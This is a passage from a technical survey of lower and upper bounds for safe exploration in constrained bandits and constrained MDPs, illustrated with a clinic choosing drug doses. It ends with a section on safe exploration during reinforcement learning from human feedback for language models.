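The problem's gap, Ξ, is the smallest such threshold over all possible mistakes, which is 1/8 in this example. Under a mild condition, the algorithm's regret is of order log²(T)/Ξ for a fixed number of drugs. Its violation is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, so it meets the lower bound by incurring many tiny violations. If the clinic ignores violations smaller than a fixed ε, the remaining violation also grows only like log²(T). Chen and colleagues prove that the dependence on 1/Ξ is unavoidable.

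### Identifying the best safe drug

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how to find the best drug when each drug's benefit and side effects are both proportional to its dose. The best drug is the one with the highest benefit at its own largest safe dose. A clinic that only has to name this drug doesn't need to know each drug's largest safe dose exactly.

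Let r be the benefit a drug provides per unit of side-effect cost, so the drug's benefit at its largest safe dose is rτ. Let Δ_i be the gap in this benefit between the best drug and drug i. With unit-variance normal noise and no other cap on doses, a learner that names the best drug with probability 1 − δ needs an expected number of samples of at least

⅔ log(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + r\*² + r_i²) / Δ_i²,

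where r\* belongs to the best drug and the sum is over all the others.

The 1 in the numerator is the usual term for comparing benefits. The other two terms arise because the constraint adds rival environments. Drug i might be the best because it is more effective than it seemed, or because it is less toxic than it seemed, so a larger dose is safe. The current best drug might also be more toxic than it seemed.

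The rivals that differ in toxicity can be harder to rule out. Raising drug i's largest safe benefit by Δ_i through effectiveness alone requires a change of Δ_i in its observed benefit at its current largest safe dose. Raising it by the same amount through toxicity alone requires a change of only about Δ_i/r_i in its observed toxicity. If r_i is 2, this change is half as large, so it takes four times as many samples to detect.

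Suppose the limit is 0.3 and two drugs have largest safe benefits of 0.6 and 0.5, so r is 2 for one and about 1.67 for the other. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,100 samples, of which only 141 come from the usual term. If the limit were 0.03 with the same largest safe benefits, the bound would be about 96,000 samples. It grows for the same reason as under strict feasibility, where a small error in the cost became a large loss of reward.

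This bound applies even to a learner that may use any safe dose from the start, so it doesn't account for the need to raise doses cautiously. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only safe doses with high probability and matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and terms that don't depend on the gaps. Caution therefore adds little when the gaps are small enough. But one of the extra terms is 1/τ⁸. For τ = 0.3, this is about 15,000, which is larger than the main term unless the gap is below about 0.02.

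Linearity lets the learner predict a drug's benefit at the limit from lower doses. If the learner knows only that benefits and costs rise smoothly with the dose, safe doses can't give it an upper bound on a drug's largest safe benefit. In that case, Wang and colleagues allow the learner to exceed the limit slightly. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also gives instance-dependent bounds for identifying the best safe arm in linear bandits.

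A constraint can change the rival environments even if the learner knows the constraint fully. Carlsson, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study learners that know which policies are permitted but don't know the rewards. A rival environment is any set of mean rewards for which a different permitted policy is best. Because the permitted policies form a polytope, it is enough to consider rivals in which a neighbouring corner has a higher expected reward than the corner that is best under the true rewards.

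Let w be the share of samples that the learner takes from each arm, and let v be the difference between the best policy π\* and a neighbouring corner. If μ is the vector of mean rewards and the noise has unit variance, the information per sample against this rival is

(μ·v)² / (2 Σ v_a²/w_a).

The learner chooses w to maximize the smallest of these values over all neighbouring corners. Dividing 0.9 log 19 (about 2.65) by this maximum gives a lower bound on the expected number of samples needed for 95% confidence.

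Suppose the clinic has three drugs but only enough of each for half of its patients. The best policy then divides the patients equally between the two best drugs.

| Mean benefits | Samples needed without the supply limit | Samples needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.49 | 120 | 212,000 |
| 1, 0.99, 0.5 | 212,000 | 130 |

Without the supply limit, the clinic only needs to identify the best drug, which is easy in the first row and hard in the second. With the limit, it has to tell the second-best drug from the worst, which is hard in the first row and easy in the second. The limit is the same in both rows, so the strictness of a constraint alone doesn't determine whether it makes learning easier or harder.

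If the learner must also obey the constraint while it samples, w has to be a permitted policy, which can only raise the lower bound. Carlsson and colleagues also tested a simple method that samples as if there were no constraint, then adjusts each arm's share of the samples to fit the permitted set. On a problem with eight arms and a constraint only on the final policy, it did worse than sampling every arm equally, because it concentrated on a comparison that didn't matter. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) covers the case where the constraints are also unknown.

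### Collecting data to evaluate a policy

Sometimes a clinic already has a new policy in mind and wants to estimate its value before adopting it. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, ask how to collect the data safely. The new policy is the target, and the learner may use other policies to gather data about it. The constraint is the one from conservative exploration, with baseline slack α, except that it applies to a safety score that is separate from the reward. (A higher score is safer.)

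Without a constraint, the learner should take more samples of actions that the target policy uses often and whose rewards vary a lot. If the learner has to estimate the variances, its mean squared error after n samples exceeds that of the ideal allocation by order n^(−3/2), up to logarithmic factors. If it runs the target policy instead, the excess is of order 1/n.

Mukherjee and colleagues show that a safety constraint can make the faster rate impossible, even for a learner that is given the variances. Their example has three actions, with safety scores of 0.5 for the default, 0.5 + α for the second and 0 for the third. The reward variance is 0.001 for the first two actions and 0.25 for the third.

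Suppose α is 0.1 and the target policy uses the three actions equally often. The ideal allocation takes 89% of its samples from the third action. But the average safety score has to be at least 0.45, so even a learner that otherwise used only the second action could take at most 25% from the third. The best permitted allocation has more than three times the ideal mean squared error. Both errors shrink like 1/n, so more data doesn't reduce the ratio between them.

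To exclude such cases, Mukherjee and colleagues assume a tractability condition. Let V₀ be the default's safety score, V₋ the lowest score of any policy and q = 1 − V₋/V₀. Their condition requires that

√n ≥ q / (Cq − α),

where C is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the reward variances, and Cq must be greater than α. As printed, this formula doesn't achieve its purpose. In the three-action example q is 1, so the condition holds for all n above 1/(C − α)² whenever C is greater than α. It therefore admits the kind of problem that it was meant to exclude.

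Under this condition, their lower bound compares the learner with a safe one that knows the variances. The learner's extra mean squared error is at least of order n^(−3/2). For an MDP with S states, A actions and L steps, the theorem gives the larger of √(SAL²)/n^(3/2) and H²SAL²/n^(3/2), where

H = (αV₀ + D) / (αV₀)

and D is the safety score of the ideal unconstrained allocation minus that of the default. The second term is the proposed additional cost of safety. But the outline of the proof arrives at the smaller of two such terms, not the larger. If that version is correct, the theorem establishes the n^(−3/2) rate but doesn't show that safety adds to it.

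The problem-dependent bound for Conservative UCB also contains a factor of 1/α. In that setting the extra default rounds reduce reward, while here they use up samples that could have improved the estimate.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The lower bounds described so far for CMDPs, including the bound for long-run averages by Wei and colleagues, are minimax. Deriving an instance-dependent bound would require identifying the rival environments of one particular CMDP, which is difficult even without a constraint. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives such a bound for unconstrained MDPs in which the learner can get from any state to any other, but the bound is hard to compute and has not yet been proven tight.

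*Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) gives a more limited result for constrained bandits, taking the worst case over a class of easier losses instead of all losses. For learners under hard constraints, it proves a lower bound of order √(ωT) + Δ√T/ρ. In the environments used to prove the bound, ω controls the size of the random part of the losses, and Δ is proportional to the extra loss of one action. The first term shrinks when ω is small. The second doesn't depend on ω and has the same form as the √T/m bound for obeying the constraints in every round, with ρ in place of the margin m.

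## How close known algorithms come to the lower bounds

The table compares the lower bounds with the guarantees of the best algorithms covered here. A is the number of arms or actions, T the number of rounds or steps, and K the number of episodes. F is Δ0/(αV0(αV0 + Δ0)), the factor in the cost of staying close to a baseline. The entries omit constants and logarithms, and newer results may have narrowed some of the gaps.

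| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly safe final policy, simulator | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples | The same | None |
| Strictly safe final policy, learning online | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes | The same | None, if the lower bound carries over |
| Strictly safe final policy, long-run averages | SAH/(ζ²ε²) samples | SA(B+H)/(ζ²ε²) | 1 + B/H |
| Strictly safe final policy, d constraints | SA/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples | The smaller of d³ and d/(1−γ), times the lower bound | The smaller of d³ and d/(1−γ) |
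| Extra regret for staying close to a baseline, bandit or tabular MDP | A × F or SAH³ × F | The same | None |
| The same, MDP with d linear features | d²H³ × F | d³H⁴ × F | dH |
| The same, bandit with adversarial rewards | A/(αV0) | A/(αV0)² | 1/(αV0) |
| Step-wise violation | √(ST) | √(ST) + S²AH² | None once T is large |
| Positive violation with no known safe policy (dependence on ζ only) | 1/ζ | 1/ζ² | 1/ζ |
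| Regret under a limit in every round, bandit | √(AT)/m | √(AT)/m | None |
| Regret under a limit in every episode, CMDP | √(SAH⁵K)/ζ | √(S²AH⁶K)/m | √(SH) if m = ζ |
| Safe exploration without a reward (dependence on ζ and ε only) | 1/(ζε²) | 1/(ζ²ε²) | 1/ζ |
| Safe exploration from human feedback (dependence on ε only) | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ |

### Rates that match

For bandits with a limit in every round, showing that the upper and lower bounds match requires an extra argument. The upper bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is √(AT)/m, but the lower bound of order √T/m used only two arms, which left a gap of up to a factor of √A for problems with more arms.

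Suppose the clinic has a safe drug that has no benefit and whose cost is m below the limit. It also has A new drugs, each with a benefit of 1 and a cost that is m above the limit. The clinic can therefore give new drugs to at most half of its patients. In environment i, drug i's cost is lower by δ. The clinic could then give drug i to slightly more than half of its patients, which would raise the average benefit by at least δ/(4m).

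A clinic that obeys the limit with probability 95% gives the new drugs to at most 52.5% of its patients on average, so at least one new drug goes to an average of at most 0.525T/A patients. With δ = √(A/T) and unit-variance noise, the divergence between the base environment and that drug's environment is at most 0.26. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the clinic has at least a 33% chance of never exceeding one half in that drug's environment, and its regret is then at least √(AT)/(4m). For ten new drugs, a million patients and m = 0.1, this lower bound is about 7,900. The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues therefore has the best possible rate for any number of arms, up to logarithmic factors.

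Known algorithms also match the lower bounds for learners that have no simulator and so can't sample a state until they reach it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that such a learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility, the same as with no constraint, and about SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) under strict feasibility.

Their learner knows the reward and cost of every action in every state and has to learn only the transition probabilities. (They say that the result extends easily to unknown rewards and costs.) It also needs the Slater margin ζ as an input. Under strict feasibility, it does the following in each episode:

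1. It estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus to every reward and subtracts one from every cost. Actions it has rarely tried therefore look better and safer than they probably are.
2. It lowers the limit on total cost by Δ = ζε/(2H).
3. It runs a primal-dual method on the estimated problem, as the simulator algorithm does, with the penalty λ rounded to a grid.
4. It follows an equal mixture of the policies from step 3 for one episode.

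At the end, it returns an equal mixture of the policies from all K episodes. Estimation errors can add about √(SAH³K) to the net violation over those episodes, while the lowered limit subtracts ΔK. The two are equal at K = SAH³/Δ², or 4SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²), and the returned mixture is safe from then on. Lowering the limit reduces the reward by at most ΔH/ζ per episode, which is ε/2.

This guarantee provides little assurance of safety during learning. For ten states, four actions, ten steps, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, Δ is 0.005. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's bound on net violation rises to 2 million after 400 million episodes and returns to zero only after 1.6 billion. Since the bound is on net violation, it doesn't limit how many episodes are unsafe, and the returned mixture may include unsafe policies.

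As in the simulator setting, the proof must account for policies chosen using the same data as the estimates. For unconstrained problems, a standard proof avoids this difficulty by comparing the learner with a policy that is optimal from every step onwards. The best permitted policy in a CMDP may not have this property. For example, in the last week of an episode, a clinic could often earn more by ignoring the limit on the total.

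Liu, Li and Yang instead update the estimated transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled. The model therefore has few versions, so the grid for λ again leaves few policies to check.

Their lower bound is less secure than their upper bound. They take the bound of Vaswani and colleagues for discounted problems and replace 1/(1−γ) with H, rather than constructing a hard episodic problem. They then point out that a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online learner needs at least as much data as a learner with a simulator.

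This leaves a factor of H unexplained. The discounted bound is measured in single samples, and each episode contains H of them, so the argument as stated gives only SAH⁴/(ζ²ε²) episodes. The missing factor probably comes from letting the transition probabilities differ at each of the H steps, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by H in unconstrained problems. A proof for the constrained case would have to include these step-dependent transitions in the hard example.

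### When safety looks nearly free

The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict much of the table. The paper studies a learner that explores without any reward and must collect enough data to find a good policy for whatever reward and constraint it receives afterwards. Every policy the learner uses while exploring must keep its expected cost within a limit. A clinic might explore this way if it wanted to study its treatments before deciding how to measure success.

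The learner knows the costs and a baseline policy whose cost is at least m below the limit. An episode's total cost and total reward each lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, SWEET, calculates an upper bound on the error in its estimate of each policy's value. It runs the baseline until it can certify that the baseline is safe with about half its margin to spare. It then runs whichever policy has the largest error bound among those it can certify as safe, and stops once this bound is small.

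SWEET also has to learn about policies that are too unsafe to run, because one of them might be the best under a later constraint. It can do this by mixing them with a safe policy. If the mixture can give an unsafe policy a weight of 1/8 and the mixture's error is at most 0.001, the unsafe policy's own error is at most 0.008.

Without constraints, SWEET needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier rate. If only the exploration has to be safe, it needs about

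(HS²A/ζ²) × (1/ε² + 1/m²).

If the final policy must also be safe, under a constraint with the same Slater margin, the term 1/ε² becomes 1/(ζ²ε²).

With ε = 0.01, m = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, safe exploration takes 104 times as many episodes as unconstrained exploration. Of that factor, 4 comes from the known margin m and goes to zero as ε shrinks, while the 100 from the Slater margin ζ remains. If the final policy must also be safe, the factor is about 10,000. So "nearly no additional" is accurate only if ζ is treated as a constant.

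The known margin has a small effect because the learner relies on it mainly at the start. As its model improves, the learner can certify policies safer than the baseline and mix untested policies with those instead of with the baseline. Sample complexity also doesn't include the reward lost during exploration, so repeating a poor baseline adds only to the number of episodes.

These results are compatible with the lower bounds. A strictly safe final policy requires a number of episodes proportional to 1/ζ², and SWEET's rate includes this factor. Safe exploration also unavoidably requires more episodes when the only route to the states the learner needs to study is far over the limit. The learner can mix that route with the safest policy, but only with a weight of order ζ, so it needs on the order of 1/ζ times as many episodes as an unrestricted learner.

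SWEET's rate has 1/ζ² instead, but the second power may be avoidable. In the tabular version, the error bound is the square root of a concave function of the policy, so the bound for a mixture that uses an untested policy with weight w is at least √w times the bound for that policy. SWEET's stopping rule is based on a factor of only w, so a less strict rule might be enough.

Huang and colleagues give a version of SWEET for MDPs that depend on unknown features of the states and actions. Its main term also contains 1/m², even though the margin m is known. This version chooses random actions at up to two steps of each episode, with probability m/6 at each. For m = 0.05, it acts randomly at both steps in only about one episode in 14,400.

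Safety also adds considerably to the learner's shortfall in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The learner balances several rewards, such as a treatment's effectiveness and convenience, and starts with a strictly safe policy whose costs it knows. After K episodes, the shortfall of its policy has an ordinary term and a safety term, and both shrink like 1/√K. The safety term is larger by a factor of H(C/m)², where C is the highest possible value of the cost being limited. With ten steps (H = 10), C = 10 and m = 1, the factor is 1,000.

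Halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes, so the number of episodes in this bound grows like 1/m⁴. With a single reward, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, and the lower bound for strict feasibility grows only like 1/ζ². If the known policy is also the safest, the two bounds still differ by a factor of order 1/m².

As in bandits, not knowing how safe the starting policy is adds only a one-time phase. Here the phase lasts of order (C/m)² episodes. For a one-step problem with one constraint, m = 0.1, 95% confidence and a million episodes, that is at most about 14,600 episodes, or 1.5% of the total.

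If the learner knows no safe policy, the initial phase in which violations can occur lasts on the order of 1/ζ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The total positive violation is therefore also of order 1/ζ², which improves on the bound for CV-OPS.

### When every episode must be safe

The main algorithms for CMDPs with a limit in every episode are OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) and DOPE (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2022). Both start from a known safe policy.

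OptPess-LP overestimates every cost by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. It runs the known policy until that policy's overestimated cost is below the midpoint between its known cost c0 and the limit. After that, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose overestimated cost is within the limit. Its regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/m, whereas the earlier algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff had regret of order T^(3/4). Liu, Li and Yang give DOPE's regret as √(S²AH⁶K)/m, which is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

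The lower bound on sample complexity also implies a lower bound on this regret. If every policy used over K episodes obeys the limit, then a policy picked from them uniformly at random is strictly safe, and its expected shortfall from the best policy is the average regret per episode. So if finding a strictly safe policy within ε of the best takes SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) episodes, the regret over K episodes must be at least of order √(SAH⁵K)/ζ.

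The table shows these rates for ten states, four actions, ten steps, m = ζ = 1 and 100 million episodes, again without constants or logarithms. The total reward available is 1 billion.

| Bound | Regret |
|---|---|
| Lower bound with no constraint | 2 million |
| Lower bound with a limit in every episode | 20 million |
| DOPE | 200 million |
| OptPess-LP | 632 million |

The constraint raises the lower bound by a factor of H/ζ, which is 10 in this example. DOPE's bound is higher by another factor of √(SH), which is also 10 here. Liu, Li and Yang trace this second factor to a method of bounding errors, not to safety. The method gives √(S²AH⁴K) even in unconstrained problems, which is √(SH) times the best rate of √(SAH³K).

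OptPess-LP loses accuracy because its error bounds are loose. Suppose an action can lead to ten states, with future rewards between 0 and 10, and the learner has tried it 100 times. For fixed future rewards, the standard error of the estimated average is at most 10/(2√100) = 0.5, because errors in different transition probabilities partly cancel. A bound that adds up the sizes of all the errors ignores this cancellation and gives about 10 × √(10/100), or 3.2. OptPess-LP also allows every next state, however rare, an error of order 1/√100, so its total is about 10. Methods that remove this excess exist for unconstrained problems. Liu, Li and Yang adapted one of them to CMDPs, but their learner may break the limit during learning.

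The lower bound contains the Slater margin ζ, while both upper bounds contain the known margin m, which may be much smaller. A two-stage use of OptPess-LP suggests that ζ, rather than m, has to appear in the regret. The learner can first run the algorithm with low cost as its reward, to search for the safest policy while obeying the limit. After about 4H⁶S³A/(m²ζ²) episodes, the mixture of the policies it has used has a cost at least ζ/2 below the limit. The learner can then restart with this mixture as its known safe policy.

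The √K term then contains ζ instead of m, and the small margin affects only the length of the first stage. But in the example above with m = 0.1, the formula gives a first stage of 1.6 trillion episodes, so the known margin may matter more in practice than the limit of large K suggests.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The T^(2/3) rate in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* comes from a two-phase algorithm. The learner first chooses at random from treatments known to be safe, then looks for the best treatment it can certify as safe.

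Suppose the first phase lasts N rounds and the learner loses 1 in each. The learner can then locate the boundary of the safe region to within about 1/√N. If the best treatment lies on that boundary, the learner may stop short of it by this much in every later round, so the total loss over T rounds is about N + T/√N. For T = 1,000,000, the loss is smallest when N is about 6,300, where it is about 18,900. If the error kept shrinking like 1/√t, the total loss would be only about 2,000. The learner doesn't have this problem if the best treatment is well inside the safe region.

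To achieve √T regret when the best treatment is on the boundary, a learner has to keep improving its estimate of the boundary while it earns reward. The usual bonus for uncertain rewards doesn't guarantee this. The best treatment may look unsafe at first, and the cautious blend the learner can certify as safe may look worse than some familiar treatment. The learner might then choose the familiar treatment and learn nothing more about the boundary.

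OptPess-LP avoids this problem in CMDPs by using a larger bonus, an idea that builds on work on constrained bandits. If the uncertainty about the best permitted policy's cost is u, mixing that policy safely with the known policy gives up a fraction of about u/m of its advantage, or at most Hu/m in reward. Liu and colleagues therefore add a bonus of this order, so the mixture always looks at least as good as the best permitted policy. Any other policy the learner chooses must look even better, so it is either close to optimal or uncertain enough to provide useful data. The larger bonus also produces the factor H/m in the regret bound.

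For linear bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues achieve √T/m even when the best action lies exactly on the boundary. The learner must observe costs, know a safe action with a positive margin, and be able to combine that action with any other, either by randomising between them or by blending them. The exponent 2/3 therefore comes from the two-phase method rather than from the difficulty of the problem.

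### Safe exploration from human feedback

Developers often train language models on human judgements of their answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a CMDP in which the model should be as helpful as possible while satisfying several harmlessness constraints. Every policy that produces answers during training must satisfy all of these constraints, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tests to see which changes help.

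They make three assumptions about margins:

- The learner knows a starting policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ν. A language model that has already had supervised training might serve as this policy.
- Whenever some of the margins fall below a level ν′, which is no larger than ν, a small change to the policy's parameters can raise all of those margins at once, at a rate of at least ℓ. This excludes cases in which every way of relaxing one tight constraint tightens another.
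- The target accuracy ε, divided by the number of constraints, is no larger than ν′.

The algorithm adds a multiple of the logarithm of each margin to the helpfulness score. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. The algorithm also keeps its steps small enough that no margin can fall by more than half in one update.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, all the margins stay positive, but the guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. If ε = 0.1 and ℓ is half the fastest rate at which a margin can change, the guaranteed minimum is 0.004 for one constraint and 0.00000004 for three. In a simulation with three constraints, the smallest margin of any policy the algorithm ran was 0.048.

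The method needs a number of answers (or conversations) of order 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² in the lower bound for a strictly safe final policy. Dividing by a small margin magnifies any error in its estimate, so the learner must estimate each margin to within order ε². This takes about 1/ε⁴ answers for each of about 1/ε² updates. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that an earlier method with directly observed rewards and costs has the same 1/ε⁶ rate, so the rate isn't due to human feedback. Human feedback does multiply the number of judgements by a factor of 1/ε², because each answer needs many evaluators. For ε = 0.1, these rates give a million answers and 100 million judgements, before constants and further terms that grow with the number of trainable parameters.

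They also tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using simulated evaluators and training only an add-on with eight parameters. The model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and none of the policies the method tried had an estimated violation. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its successive policies had a negative estimated margin. The primal-dual method's safe policies averaged 2.86, so some of the first method's lower score comes from its caution rather than from the constraint itself.
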